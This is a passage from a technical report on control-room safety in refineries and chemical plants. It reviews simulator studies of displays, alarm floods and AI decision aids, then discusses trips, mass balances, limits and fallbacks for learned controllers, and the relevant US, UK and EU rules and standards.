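| Faults dealt with successfully | 70% | 95.5% |
| Faults noticed before the first alarm | 10% | 47.7% |

Each operator faced nine faults, but the paper gives times for only four of them. The percentages also fit four faults per operator. That would mean operators succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts with the conventional screens and 42 of 44 with the redesigned ones. It would also mean they detected the fault early 4 times with the conventional screens and 21 times with the redesigned ones.

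The difference in times is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper reports a probability below 0.001 of such a difference if the screens had no effect, although its own test statistic corresponds to about 0.003. More seriously, the experimenters did not assign operators to screens at random, so any other difference between the two plants or their staff could have affected the result. They tested the operators' knowledge, recorded their experience, and judged the groups equally skilled. But NOVA had trained operators extensively on simulators before the new plant started up, which may have made them better at simulator exercises. NOVA and the consortium, which had developed the displays together, paid for the study.

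Trade articles still quote the results without mentioning these limits. A table in PTQ (2025) lists the rise in successes from 70 to 96 per cent as a 37 per cent improvement, which is relative to the starting value.

Neither account of the experiment mentions a fault in which an instrument gave a false reading. The new displays might well have helped at Milford Haven, where an operator could have seen a full vessel and an empty one together. At Texas City, a graph of the level would have shown the steady fall that the operator expected, so it would have helped only if he had also looked at graphs of the flows.

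Having to look for information makes an operator's job harder. Research on nuclear control rooms, including simulator studies, found that operators under a high workload call up fewer displays and can miss information they need.

Designers of ecological displays start from the physical laws that govern the process, such as the mass balance, and draw the display so that operators can see when a law seems to be broken. Jamieson (2007) tested such displays with professional operators on an industrial petrochemical simulator. One version was based only on an analysis of the process, while another also took account of the operators' tasks. The operators had to notice, diagnose and respond to several kinds of event, and they finished faster with ecological displays than with conventional ones.

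Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-plant simulator. Ecological displays gave the operators a marked advantage in monitoring for unanticipated events. This advantage is more relevant to the accidents than faster handling of familiar faults, because the crew at Three Mile Island faced a combination of readings they had never practised.

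These displays could also reveal a faulty instrument, but experimenters would have to falsify a reading to learn whether operators suspect the instrument or look for a leak.

### Alarm rates

Stanton and colleagues asked people to pick out target alarms from a stream of others. The targets made up 2, 6 or 10 per cent of the alarms, and a new alarm arrived every 1, 4 or 8 seconds. How well people detected the targets depended on how fast alarms arrived, but not on what share of them were targets. At Milford Haven an alarm arrived every 2.3 seconds, which is within the range tested, so a higher proportion of important alarms might not have helped much.

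Stanton and colleagues recommended defining and presenting alarms better, because operators rarely have to acknowledge each alarm as it arrives. They did not conclude that plants should block alarms that have already been triggered.

Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, used much lower alarm rates on a simulated liquid pipeline. Participants' performance dropped severely when the rate rose from 10 to 20 alarms in ten minutes. They responded faster when the screen grouped alarms by category instead of listing them in order of arrival. A later article with the same title recommends no more than one alarm a minute.

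When 20 alarms came in ten minutes, students who saw them grouped by priority answered the high-priority ones faster by letting the others wait, according to Chemical Processing. But these tests lasted only ten minutes and had as many high-priority alarms as low-priority ones.

A second set of experiments used refinery operators and pipeline controllers, who worked for an hour at 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. Control Design's *How to Build a Better Operator* reports that response times rose only slightly until the rate reached 30, when alarms began to queue up more. The professionals did only a little better than students at 10 alarms per ten minutes but were twice as fast at 20. Experiments with students may therefore underestimate trained operators' ability to cope with a heavy load.

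The highest of these rates, 30 alarms in ten minutes, is one every 20 seconds. The surviving record from Milford Haven shows a rate more than eight times as high. The pipeline experiments also measured how quickly and accurately people responded to alarms, which is a different skill from finding a fault that has set off no alarm or the wrong one.

In an experiment with software that predicted alarms before they went off, participants reached a diagnosis sooner, but their diagnoses were no more likely to be correct.

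### A valve that only appeared to close

The Center for Operator Performance, a research group, ran an experiment reproducing the false valve indication that misled operators at Three Mile Island and Milford Haven. The participants were 11 working operators from a Canadian ethylene plant, with experience ranging from several months to 30 years. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* describes the experiment.

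Each session began with the failure of a large refrigeration compressor. The emergency procedure required the operator to isolate the plant by closing valves and stopping pumps. One valve stayed open when the operator tried to close it, but the display showed it as closed. The operator had to discover the fault while dealing with the rest of the emergency.

The experimenters varied the number of alarms and whether the operator worked with "safe park", an automatic sequence that puts the plant into a safe state. Operators received about 250 alarms, or about five when software suppressed those that were bound to follow from the compressor failure. Safe park reduced the number of control actions from about 120 to eight. Every operator worked under all four combinations, in random order and with a different faulty valve each time.

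After each session the operators rated their workload. The experimenters also measured how much gas the simulated plant burned at its flare between the first alarm and the moment the operator identified the faulty valve, so a slower diagnosis gave a higher total.

With safe park, operators reported a lower workload and flared less gas. With only five alarms instead of 250, they also reported a lower workload but flared about the same amount, so having fewer alarms did not noticeably help them find the valve. This supports the view that the alarm flood at Milford Haven explains the missed flare drum alarm better than it explains the failure to suspect the stuck valve. However, the experiment had only 11 operators and could easily have missed a moderate benefit from having fewer alarms.

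The trade article's conclusion is more enthusiastic, crediting the two techniques together with reducing response time, workload and flaring by 35 to 70 per cent, but the reduction in flaring came from the automation. That reduction is hard to interpret as faster diagnosis, because safe park may have directly reduced the flow of gas to the flare. The abstract of *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (2022), a journal article on the experiment, lists three levels of alarm management, one more than the trade article describes.

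The largest difference from a real accident is that the experimenters told the operators in advance that a valve would fail. Suppose an operator closes 40 valves during the emergency and knows that one of them is faulty. Before looking at any readings, the operator should give each valve a 1 in 40 chance of being the faulty one. If valves in the real plant fail to close without any indication once in 10,000 times, the chance for each valve is:

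(1 ÷ 40) ÷ (1 ÷ 10,000) = 250 times smaller

An operator who checks a valve in the experiment might therefore never think of checking it at work. (The numbers of valves and failures are invented.)

### Taking over from automation

Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves people poorly prepared to take over has also led to experiments. In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris had participants do a navigation task using an expert system, software that applies rules written by specialists. When the system failed, participants who had relied on more automation took longer to make decisions. Their situation awareness was also lower, though less so when they had kept more control over the task.

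The most cited summary of such work, a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, combined 18 experiments and ranked each system by its degree of automation. Software can gather information, interpret it, choose an action or carry the action out. The degree of automation rises as software takes over later steps or leaves people less say in them.

With more automation, people generally performed better and had a lower workload as long as the automation worked. They performed worse when it failed, and their situation awareness was lower. The harm was most likely when software chose actions instead of only interpreting information. On this evidence, a fault detector that flags contradictory readings should harm operators' understanding less than an aid that chooses which valve they should open.

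Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning later questioned whether this trade-off exists in complex workplaces. They found no sign of it in an experiment with licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator. Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested the trade-off. The dispute matters for refineries because results from simple laboratory tasks may not apply to trained crews with many sources of information. However, an experiment on how people cope with failed automation must include a failure, preferably one they don't expect.

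The ethylene experiment doesn't settle the matter. Safe park worked correctly in every session, and the operators had known it for years.

### Advice from an AI system

A group of researchers in Italy, Ireland and Denmark has tested AI advice in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe the design. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25. They received 30 to 45 minutes of training, then dealt with three faults in sessions of up to 18 minutes:

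- The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to set the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply failed. The backup started slowly, so the participant had to reduce the power of the methanol pump to keep the tank's pressure from falling too far.
- A cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor and caused an alarm flood. Only a field operator could repair it, so the participant had to keep the reactor temperature under control in the meantime.

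The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 23. The first had plain white alarms and procedures on paper, and the second had alarms coloured by priority. The third had coloured alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had an AI aid as well.

The aid combined a probability model, built mainly from the plant's physical equations, with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The model checked for contradictions, such as a nitrogen flow lower than automatic control should have delivered. It identified the probable fault and recommended a range for the remedy, such as 4 to 7 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour. The controller then suggested an exact value, such as 5.6. Abbas and colleagues report that the screen showed only the range if the exact value fell outside it.

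#### Speed and success

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared the results of 87 participants. During the alarm flood, people with coloured alarms kept the reactor under control for longer than people with white ones, and fewer of them let it reach its highest temperature alarm. Moving the procedures from paper to the screen made little difference.

Some of these findings may be accidental. Amazu and colleagues ran 31 statistical tests to compare the first two groups. Even if coloring the alarms had no effect at all, the expected number of apparently significant results would be:

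31 × 0.05 = 1.55

The reported difference in how many people let the reactor overheat (p = 0.034) could have arisen this way. The effect on how long they kept control (p = 0.002) is more convincing.

The AI aid had a much clearer effect in the first two faults. The table gives the average time from the start of the fault to the participant's first manual adjustment:

| Fault | Without the aid | With the aid |
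|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 276 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 seconds | 63 seconds |
| Cooling fault with alarm flood | 190 seconds | 117 seconds |

People with the aid also restored the tank's pressure sooner in the first two faults. In the alarm flood, however, neither the difference in the table nor the difference in how many people let the reactor overheat was statistically significant. The only clear effect was that people with the aid acknowledged more alarms.

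The aid may still have helped in an alarm flood. If it had halved the proportion of people who let the reactor overheat, from 50 to 25 per cent, an experiment with 21 people in each group would have had less than an even chance of detecting the improvement.

It is also hard to tell which part of the aid helped. The aid often warned participants before the first alarm, so they could start earlier than people who had to wait for one. It replaced a long procedure with a few steps that suited the situation. The learned controller supplied only the exact settings. A fairer test of learned advice would give both groups the same warning and short procedure, but give only one group the controller's settings.

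#### What participants understood

Questionnaires after each session showed no significant difference in situation awareness between people with and without the aid. During the sessions, the researchers also measured it by asking participants about the state of the plant and scoring the answers from 1 to 5. People with the aid scored lower, which would fit the trade-off that Onnasch and colleagues described.

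But the questions published by Amazu and colleagues differ between the groups. Participants without the aid are to explain why an alarm went off, while the questions for the others include what the aid suggested and whether the suggestion was clear. If the researchers used the questions this way, the scores measured partly different things. The lower awareness is plausible, but confirming it would require another experiment with identical questions.

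Eye tracking showed that people with the aid looked more at its suggestions than at the procedures. In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) found that, among 41 participants, pupils were 5 to 9 per cent smaller with the aid. Pulse, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, so the researchers concluded that the aid reduced the load on operators. Smaller pupils could also mean that participants were thinking less about the plant, which would be harmful if the aid were wrong.

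#### Wrong advice

Abbas and colleagues treated the learned controllers' suggestions as the best possible, so the experiment did not test whether people would reject a bad suggestion. Participants whose settings differed more from the advice took longer to recover the plant, as would be expected when the advice is good. If the advice had been bad, the participants who followed it most closely would have done the most harm.

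The aid sometimes recommended an unsuccessful remedy first. In the second fault, its model attributed the problem to a control valve, then to the nitrogen supply when the problem persisted ten seconds later. In the third, it first recommended adjusting the cooling water by hand and, when that didn't work, calling a supervisor. The software corrected itself in both cases using accurate readings. With a false flow reading, it might have detected no contradiction or attributed the fault to the wrong equipment.

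An experiment needs wrong advice to reveal how much operators contribute. Suppose that an aid is right in 95 faults out of 100. Operators who accept everything it suggests will handle 95 correctly. Operators who recognize and correct three of the five mistakes will handle 98. If experimenters use only faults that the aid gets right, both groups will score 100 per cent, and the experiment will not show which operators are checking the advice. (These figures are invented.)

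#### Explanations

Participants also rated how well the aid explained its suggestions. Those who gave higher ratings tended to score higher for situation awareness, but Abbas and colleagues do not list this among the relationships that stayed significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. A correlation would also not show whether the explanation helped people understand the plant or whether understanding the plant made the explanation easier to follow.

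To find out whether explanations from control software help operators, researchers would have to give them to some operators and withhold them from others. Showing that software can compute an explanation is not enough, because an explanation can be accurate and still mislead. If a controller closes a tank's outlet because the level transmitter reads lower than the true level, "I closed the valve because the level was low" correctly describes the controller's reason, but the tank will still overflow.

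Assistants based on language models need the same kind of test, in which they give operators some wrong diagnoses among the right ones. They can express a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one, so operators can't judge the advice by how convincing it sounds.

Abbas and colleagues also propose software that predicts from a plant's logs whether an operator is about to fail and could then suggest letting automation take over. They based the prediction on recorded sessions, so only a new experiment could show that the software's interventions prevent more errors than they cause.

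### What simulators leave out

Most experiments test one person at a time, while control rooms depend on crews. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes a study of machine-learning advice for power grids, run in a realistic control room with 16 consoles. The participants had substantial expertise, but the researchers tested them individually instead of as a full team because COVID restrictions limited the room's capacity. In a crew, a colleague can question a diagnosis or go and look at a valve, but shared training can also lead everyone to the same mistake, as at Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse.

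Fatigue is difficult to reproduce ethically or affordably. Operators at Texas City had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row before the explosion. Sessions in the ethylene experiment lasted 10 to 45 minutes, each followed by a short break.

A simulated shutdown costs nothing, so the experiments also lack the pressure that kept the cracking unit at Milford Haven running for five hours. Experimenters can recreate that pressure, sometimes unintentionally, by how they score results. In the formaldehyde experiment, they ranked a shutdown as worse than air entering the methanol tank, although air there can create a flammable mixture. A participant who shut the plant down because the readings made no sense would have scored poorly for what might be the safest decision in a real plant.

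Long periods of uneventful running are the hardest condition to reproduce, and the most important one for learned controllers. In the formaldehyde experiment, the fault began 60 seconds after the session started. The learned controller at Yokkaichi ran for 35 days in its first trial without a manual takeover:

35 × 24 × 60 = 50,400 minutes

An operator who has to take over after weeks of automatic control may be out of practice, as Bainbridge warned, or may have stopped checking the controller's work. A participant who has just finished training and is waiting for something to go wrong has not had time for either to happen.

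## Safeguards and rules, and the evidence for them

The Health and Safety Executive's 1997 report on Milford Haven recommended overview displays that include mass balances, operators who can calculate a balance themselves, training for upsets, clear guidance on when to shut down, and hazard reviews of modifications. It also recommended that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm. An operator has to see an alarm, believe it and choose the right action, and investigators found nobody who had seen the alarm on the flare drum.

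Major accidents are too rare for a controlled trial comparing refineries with and without these safeguards. The evidence for them comes mostly from analyses of where each would have interrupted a known accident, reliability calculations, and a few simulator experiments.

### Trips that need no diagnosis

An independent trip acts whatever the operator believes and whatever the control system is doing.

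At Grangemouth, the disconnected trip would have closed the valve between the two separators before the oil ran out and hydrogen flowed through after it. At Buncefield, the switch at the top of the tank would have stopped the flow of petrol shortly before the tank overflowed at 5:37 a.m. The debutaniser at Milford Haven had no trip. One that cut off the feed when the vessel overfilled would have acted hours before the explosion, but the liquid would then have backed up into the deethaniser, which would have needed its own trip.

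A trip protects a plant only as long as it works, and a fault in one can go unnoticed for years because it normally has nothing to do. For a device that engineers test at regular intervals, a common approximation is:

average chance of failing when needed = hidden failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2

Suppose a level switch develops a hidden fault once in 50 years, or 0.02 times a year. If it is tested every year, its average chance of failing when needed is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01, or 1 in 100. Testing it only every ten years raises that chance to 1 in 10. The formula applies only if each test finds any fault and leaves the switch working. At Buncefield, a level switch was out of action because its test lever had no padlock, so a test should end with a check that the device is back in service.

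At Texas City, connecting the broken high-level switch to the feed valve would have changed nothing.

Trips also shut plants down when nothing is wrong. If a refinery has 20 trips and each acts falsely once in ten years, it will have two unnecessary shutdowns a year. Each costs production and leads to another start-up, when accidents are more likely. A common remedy is to install three sensors and trip only when two of them agree. Suppose each sensor gives a false signal once in ten years and technicians take three days to repair it. A false trip then requires one of the other two sensors to fail during those three days:

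3 × 0.1 × 2 × 0.1 × (3 ÷ 365) = 0.0005 a year, or about once in 2,000 years

Even with a single sensor, the trip may be well worth having. Suppose, using invented figures, that a vessel would overfill dangerously once in 100 years without the trip, and that the trip fails 1 time in 100. The trip then reduces accidents from one in 100 years to one in 10,000 years. If it also acts falsely once in ten years, and one restart in 10,000 ends in an accident, the false trips add one accident in 100,000 years. On these figures, false trips mainly cost money, but they become dangerous if people get tired of them and bypass the device.

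Operators can also override automatic protection because they misunderstand the plant, as the crew at Three Mile Island did when they cut the emergency injection of cooling water. Engineers can prevent anyone from cutting the flow until the pressure recovers, but then operators can't stop an injection that started by mistake.

An independent trip should work equally well with a learned controller, because it responds to the level regardless of why the controller moved a valve. But the trip may have to act more often if the controller runs the plant closer to its limits. If it has to act ten times as often, with the same chance of failing each time, there will be ten times as many accidents that it fails to prevent.

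### Valve positions and mass balances

A position sensor on the relief valve at Three Mile Island would have shown that the valve was still open 13 seconds into the accident. At Milford Haven, a sensor on valve B would have shown that the valve was shut at 9:40 a.m., more than three and a half hours before the explosion.

Valve position sensors usually track the stem, the rod that moves the plug inside the valve. If the plug comes off the stem, the sensor can show the valve as open while the plug is blocking the pipe. A position sensor also would not have helped the engineer at Monaca, where the valve moved as commanded.

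A learned controller also needs the measured valve position. If its inputs include only its own command signals, it cannot directly distinguish a stuck valve from a change in the process. Engineers can also add a fixed rule that alerts the operator and turns off the controller if the commanded and measured positions differ by more than, say, 10 percentage points for a minute.

A control system can also work out a mass balance continuously. With petrol entering the tank at Buncefield at 550 cubic metres an hour, an alarm set to sound when 50 cubic metres were missing from the balance would have needed:

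50 ÷ 550 × 60 = 5.5 minutes

With a material balance, Buncefield's supervisors would have detected the stuck gauge within six minutes, almost two and a half hours before the overflow. But neither they nor Grangemouth's operators had the flow data that a balance needs. Even with good meters, changes in density can set off false alarms during start-up.

Because the display experiments don't appear to have included false instrument readings, the case for live balances comes mainly from the accidents themselves.

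Doing a balance by hand requires no new equipment, but operators have to think of doing it. A start-up procedure can solve this by requiring a balance every half hour, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The check works equally well with a learned controller.

### Training for upsets and authority to shut down

Simulator training lets operators practise faults they may never have seen. At Three Mile Island, it could have helped most in the first few minutes if the crew had practised a leak from the top of the pressurizer, but they had learned the wrong response on their simulator. Before relying on a simulator to train operators for upsets, a plant should compare it with records of real upsets, including those at other plants, such as the one at Davis-Besse.

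Operators who work with a learned controller also need to practise running the plant without it. Some exercises should give the controller a false reading without warning the operator. An operator who has seen the controller act on a failed transmitter's reading as if it were correct may be more willing to question the controller later.

Sometimes nobody finds the cause of a problem in time, and the safest step is to stop the process. Operators can do this without a correct diagnosis if they have clear authority and a definite condition for using it. For example, a rule might require them to cut the feed if a vessel has been overfull for 30 minutes and nobody can explain why. At Milford Haven, such a rule would probably have stopped the cracking unit during the morning.

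Shutting down has its own hazards, and a plant that stops after every unexplained reading will restart often. Formal authority to stop a unit may also have little effect when managers want it to keep running. At Toledo, the night shift would have had to overrule a decision that managers had made a few hours earlier.

Operators also need authority to turn off a learned controller. During the 35-day trial at Yokkaichi, they telephoned to ask whether they could stop it, and such a call would take too long in a fast upset. Turning the controller off does not make the plant safe, because the operator then has to run the plant by hand or rely on simpler loops, perhaps after weeks without practice.

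### Reviewing modifications, including retraining

A hazard review examines how a change will affect the plant in an upset as well as in normal running. A review at Milford Haven in 1991 would have shown how slowly the flare drum would empty after the change. At Toledo, operators could have learned from a review of the new level instrument that water would spill over at a reading of 69 per cent.

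A review can miss the important question, as the hazard studies at Milford Haven apparently did. Improvised changes, such as the steam hose there, may get no review at all.

Retraining a learned controller should count as a modification because it can change how the controller responds to every combination of readings. Engineers can't review the change by reading the parameters, but they can run the old and new versions on the same recorded situations and compare their valve moves. They should look at the largest differences as well as the average. If two versions agree exactly in 990 situations and differ by 50 percentage points in the other ten, the average difference is:

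10 × 50 ÷ 1,000 = 0.5 percentage points

Those ten situations may be the ones that matter. Because plant records contain few upsets, engineers also have to add simulated ones with stuck valves and failed transmitters. A controller that kept learning in service would need a new review after every change, so it is more practical to train a copy and install it only after testing. Keeping the previous version ready, as the staff at Yokkaichi do, lets engineers switch back quickly if the tests missed something.

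### Hard limits and a simple fallback

Engineers can put fixed limits between a learned controller and the valves:

valve opening = the controller's output, but never below 20 or above 90 per cent

A further limit might allow the valve to move no more than 2 percentage points a minute, which gives operators time to notice a mistake. Such limits are easy to read and test, even if the controller is opaque. *Characterisation of AI*, from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, takes a similar approach, with monitors that limit an AI system and set paths for recovering from its faults.

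It is hard to choose limits on valve opening and speed that are safe in every situation. At Texas City, a minimum opening of 20 per cent on the outlet valve would have let some liquid out of the tower throughout the start-up. But at Grangemouth, the same minimum on the valve between the separators would have drained the remaining oil and let the hydrogen through. A limit on valve speed is also unhelpful when an upset requires the valve to move fast. The limits therefore have to depend on the state of the plant, which software can only determine from measurements.

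If the learned controller fails or its readings go outside the range it was trained on, the plant can fall back to a simple control loop. The change can itself cause an upset. Suppose the level is at its target of 50 per cent, but because of a partial blockage the learned controller has the outlet valve 75 per cent open. The simple rule used earlier, 40 + 2 × (level − 50), gives 40 per cent. The valve would close by 35 points and the vessel would start to fill. Engineers can avoid the jump by starting from the valve's current position:

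valve opening = 75 + 2 × (level − 50)

The fallback helps when the learned controller is at fault, but not when the equipment is, as at Milford Haven.

### When the controller and its supervisor share a sensor

A fallback loop that uses the same level transmitter as the learned controller will repeat the controller's mistake if the transmitter is wrong. The same transmitter may also supply the operator's screen, the alarm, the valve limits and the fault-detection software. They would then all agree on the wrong level, which would look reassuring.

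Suppose a transmitter has a 1 in 100 chance of being badly wrong at a given moment. If the controller and the trip share one transmitter, the chance that both get a badly wrong reading is also 1 in 100. If they use separate transmitters that fail independently, the chance is 1 in 10,000.

Two transmitters are rarely that independent. If a tenth of failures come from a cause that affects both, the chance that both are wrong is:

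0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.0011, or about 1 in 900

The false reading at Texas City probably occurred because the displacer transmitter was calibrated from an outdated data sheet. A second displacer transmitter calibrated from the same sheet would have been wrong in the same way. A level switch of a different type would have been a better check, if someone had tested it.

A learned model that supervises a controller can miss the same problems as the controller if both were trained on the same records. A fixed mass balance or a simple switch may therefore be a more useful check than another learned model.

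### What the law requires

The United States has the most detailed binding rules among those considered here. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a Risk Management Program for plants that hold more than a set quantity of listed hazardous substances. Its strictest level, Program 3, covers refineries and many chemical plants. The regulations, published online in the eCFR, require these plants to:

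- review the technical basis and safety effects of changes to technology, equipment and procedures, and train the affected staff before start-up;
- inspect and test sensors, alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown systems, and record each test;
- state in their operating procedures when an emergency shutdown is required and which qualified operators are responsible for it;
- give operators refresher training at least every three years;
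- update their hazard analysis at least every five years, including the consequences if controls fail.

The rule on changes exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specifications. A company might argue that a retrained controller qualifies, especially if the specifications list only its inputs, outputs and limits. The company could remove this doubt by also specifying how the controller must respond in a set of test situations.

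Plants do not always follow binding rules. When the Texas City refinery started up a tower with defective level instruments in 2005, US rules already required plants to test their instruments and correct defects.

Amendments from 2024 require plants, by 10 May 2027, to give a qualified operator in charge of a unit authority to shut it down partly or completely if there is potential for a catastrophic release. In February 2026 the EPA proposed to remove this requirement. It argued in the Federal Register (2026) that existing rules on procedures, training and maintenance already cover the matter, and that the extra provision causes confusion without demonstrable safety benefit. The law firm Spencer Fane wrote in August that a final rule was expected later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026).

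The lack of a demonstrated benefit is a weak argument, because plants do not have to comply until 2027 and there has been little chance to collect evidence. The EPA's point about duplication is stronger. The rule on emergency shutdown procedures already existed at the time of the Toledo accident, but the night shift's coordinator still said he had no technical guidance, and formal authority alone would not have told him when to stop.

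The 2024 amendments also require refineries and chemical plants to consider safety measures in a fixed order, starting with safer designs and ending with procedures. Some plants, including those that have had a reportable accident since their last hazard analysis, must implement at least one measure. They can't reject stronger measures as impracticable solely because of cost. At Monaca, Shell relied on 11 administrative controls, which would come last in this order. The largest savings in the EPA's proposal, about $168 million a year, are in the cost of implementing the required measures.

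The EPA also has to decide how to judge whether audits by outside experts work. Under one option in its proposal, it would require audits only at plants with two reportable accidents in five years, and compare each plant's accidents before and afterwards. That comparison could easily make audits look effective when they aren't, because many plants selected just after a bad period will have fewer accidents even without an audit. Of 801 US facilities that had a reportable accident between 2004 and 2013, 522 (65 per cent) had no other within ten years.

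British law sets objectives and leaves the methods to companies, so it applies to AI without naming it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says a company must assess the risks of any AI that affects health and safety at work and reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. This legal duty doesn't specify which limits or tests a learned controller needs in a refinery. HSE plans to publish guidance in 2026/27 and is studying how relying on AI affects people's performance in high-hazard industries. In a report on about 250 uses of AI, HSE named the control of equipment and process plant as one of four main areas, according to Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health*.

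The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Amendments delaying those duties were in force by late July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Learned controllers could come under the Act in two ways:

| Route into the high-risk category | Applies from | Would it cover a refinery controller? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety components of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 | Probably not, since the 2024 list covers gas, water, heating and electricity supply but not oil refining or chemicals |
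| Safety components of products under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 | Possibly, if the controller is a safety component of, for example, pressure equipment that needs an outside assessment |

SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the date for critical infrastructure, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms both dates. An ordinary learned controller that only saves steam and is backed by independent trips seems likely to fall outside the category, but this is uncertain because the Act's definition of a safety component includes one whose failure endangers people or property. A controller could meet that part even if its designers never gave it a safety function.

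### Standards and guidance

IEC 61511 is the main international standard for automatic protection in process plants. It calls for the control system to be separate and independent enough that its failure does not compromise the protection, unless the control system itself meets the standard. It also restricts the use of one sensor for both control and protection when a fault in that sensor could create the danger and disable the trip. Under these rules, a plant run by a learned controller needs a separate level measurement for the trip, however well the controller performs.

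A standard can acquire legal weight even though it is not a law. The EPA's rules require plants to follow "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", and engineers widely regard IEC 61511 and its American version as such practices. A company that departs from the standard may have to show that its own method is equally safe.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) is the first international document specifically about AI and safety functions. It is an advisory technical report that describes risks and methods. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design one, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. The plants with learned controllers described earlier are closest to the last case, because they kept their existing interlocks or safety functions.

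Its planned successor, TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a draft of the examples on 11 April 2026. Once the requirements are published, companies and their customers will have definite criteria for testing a system, but these will be binding only where a law, a regulator or a contract makes them so.
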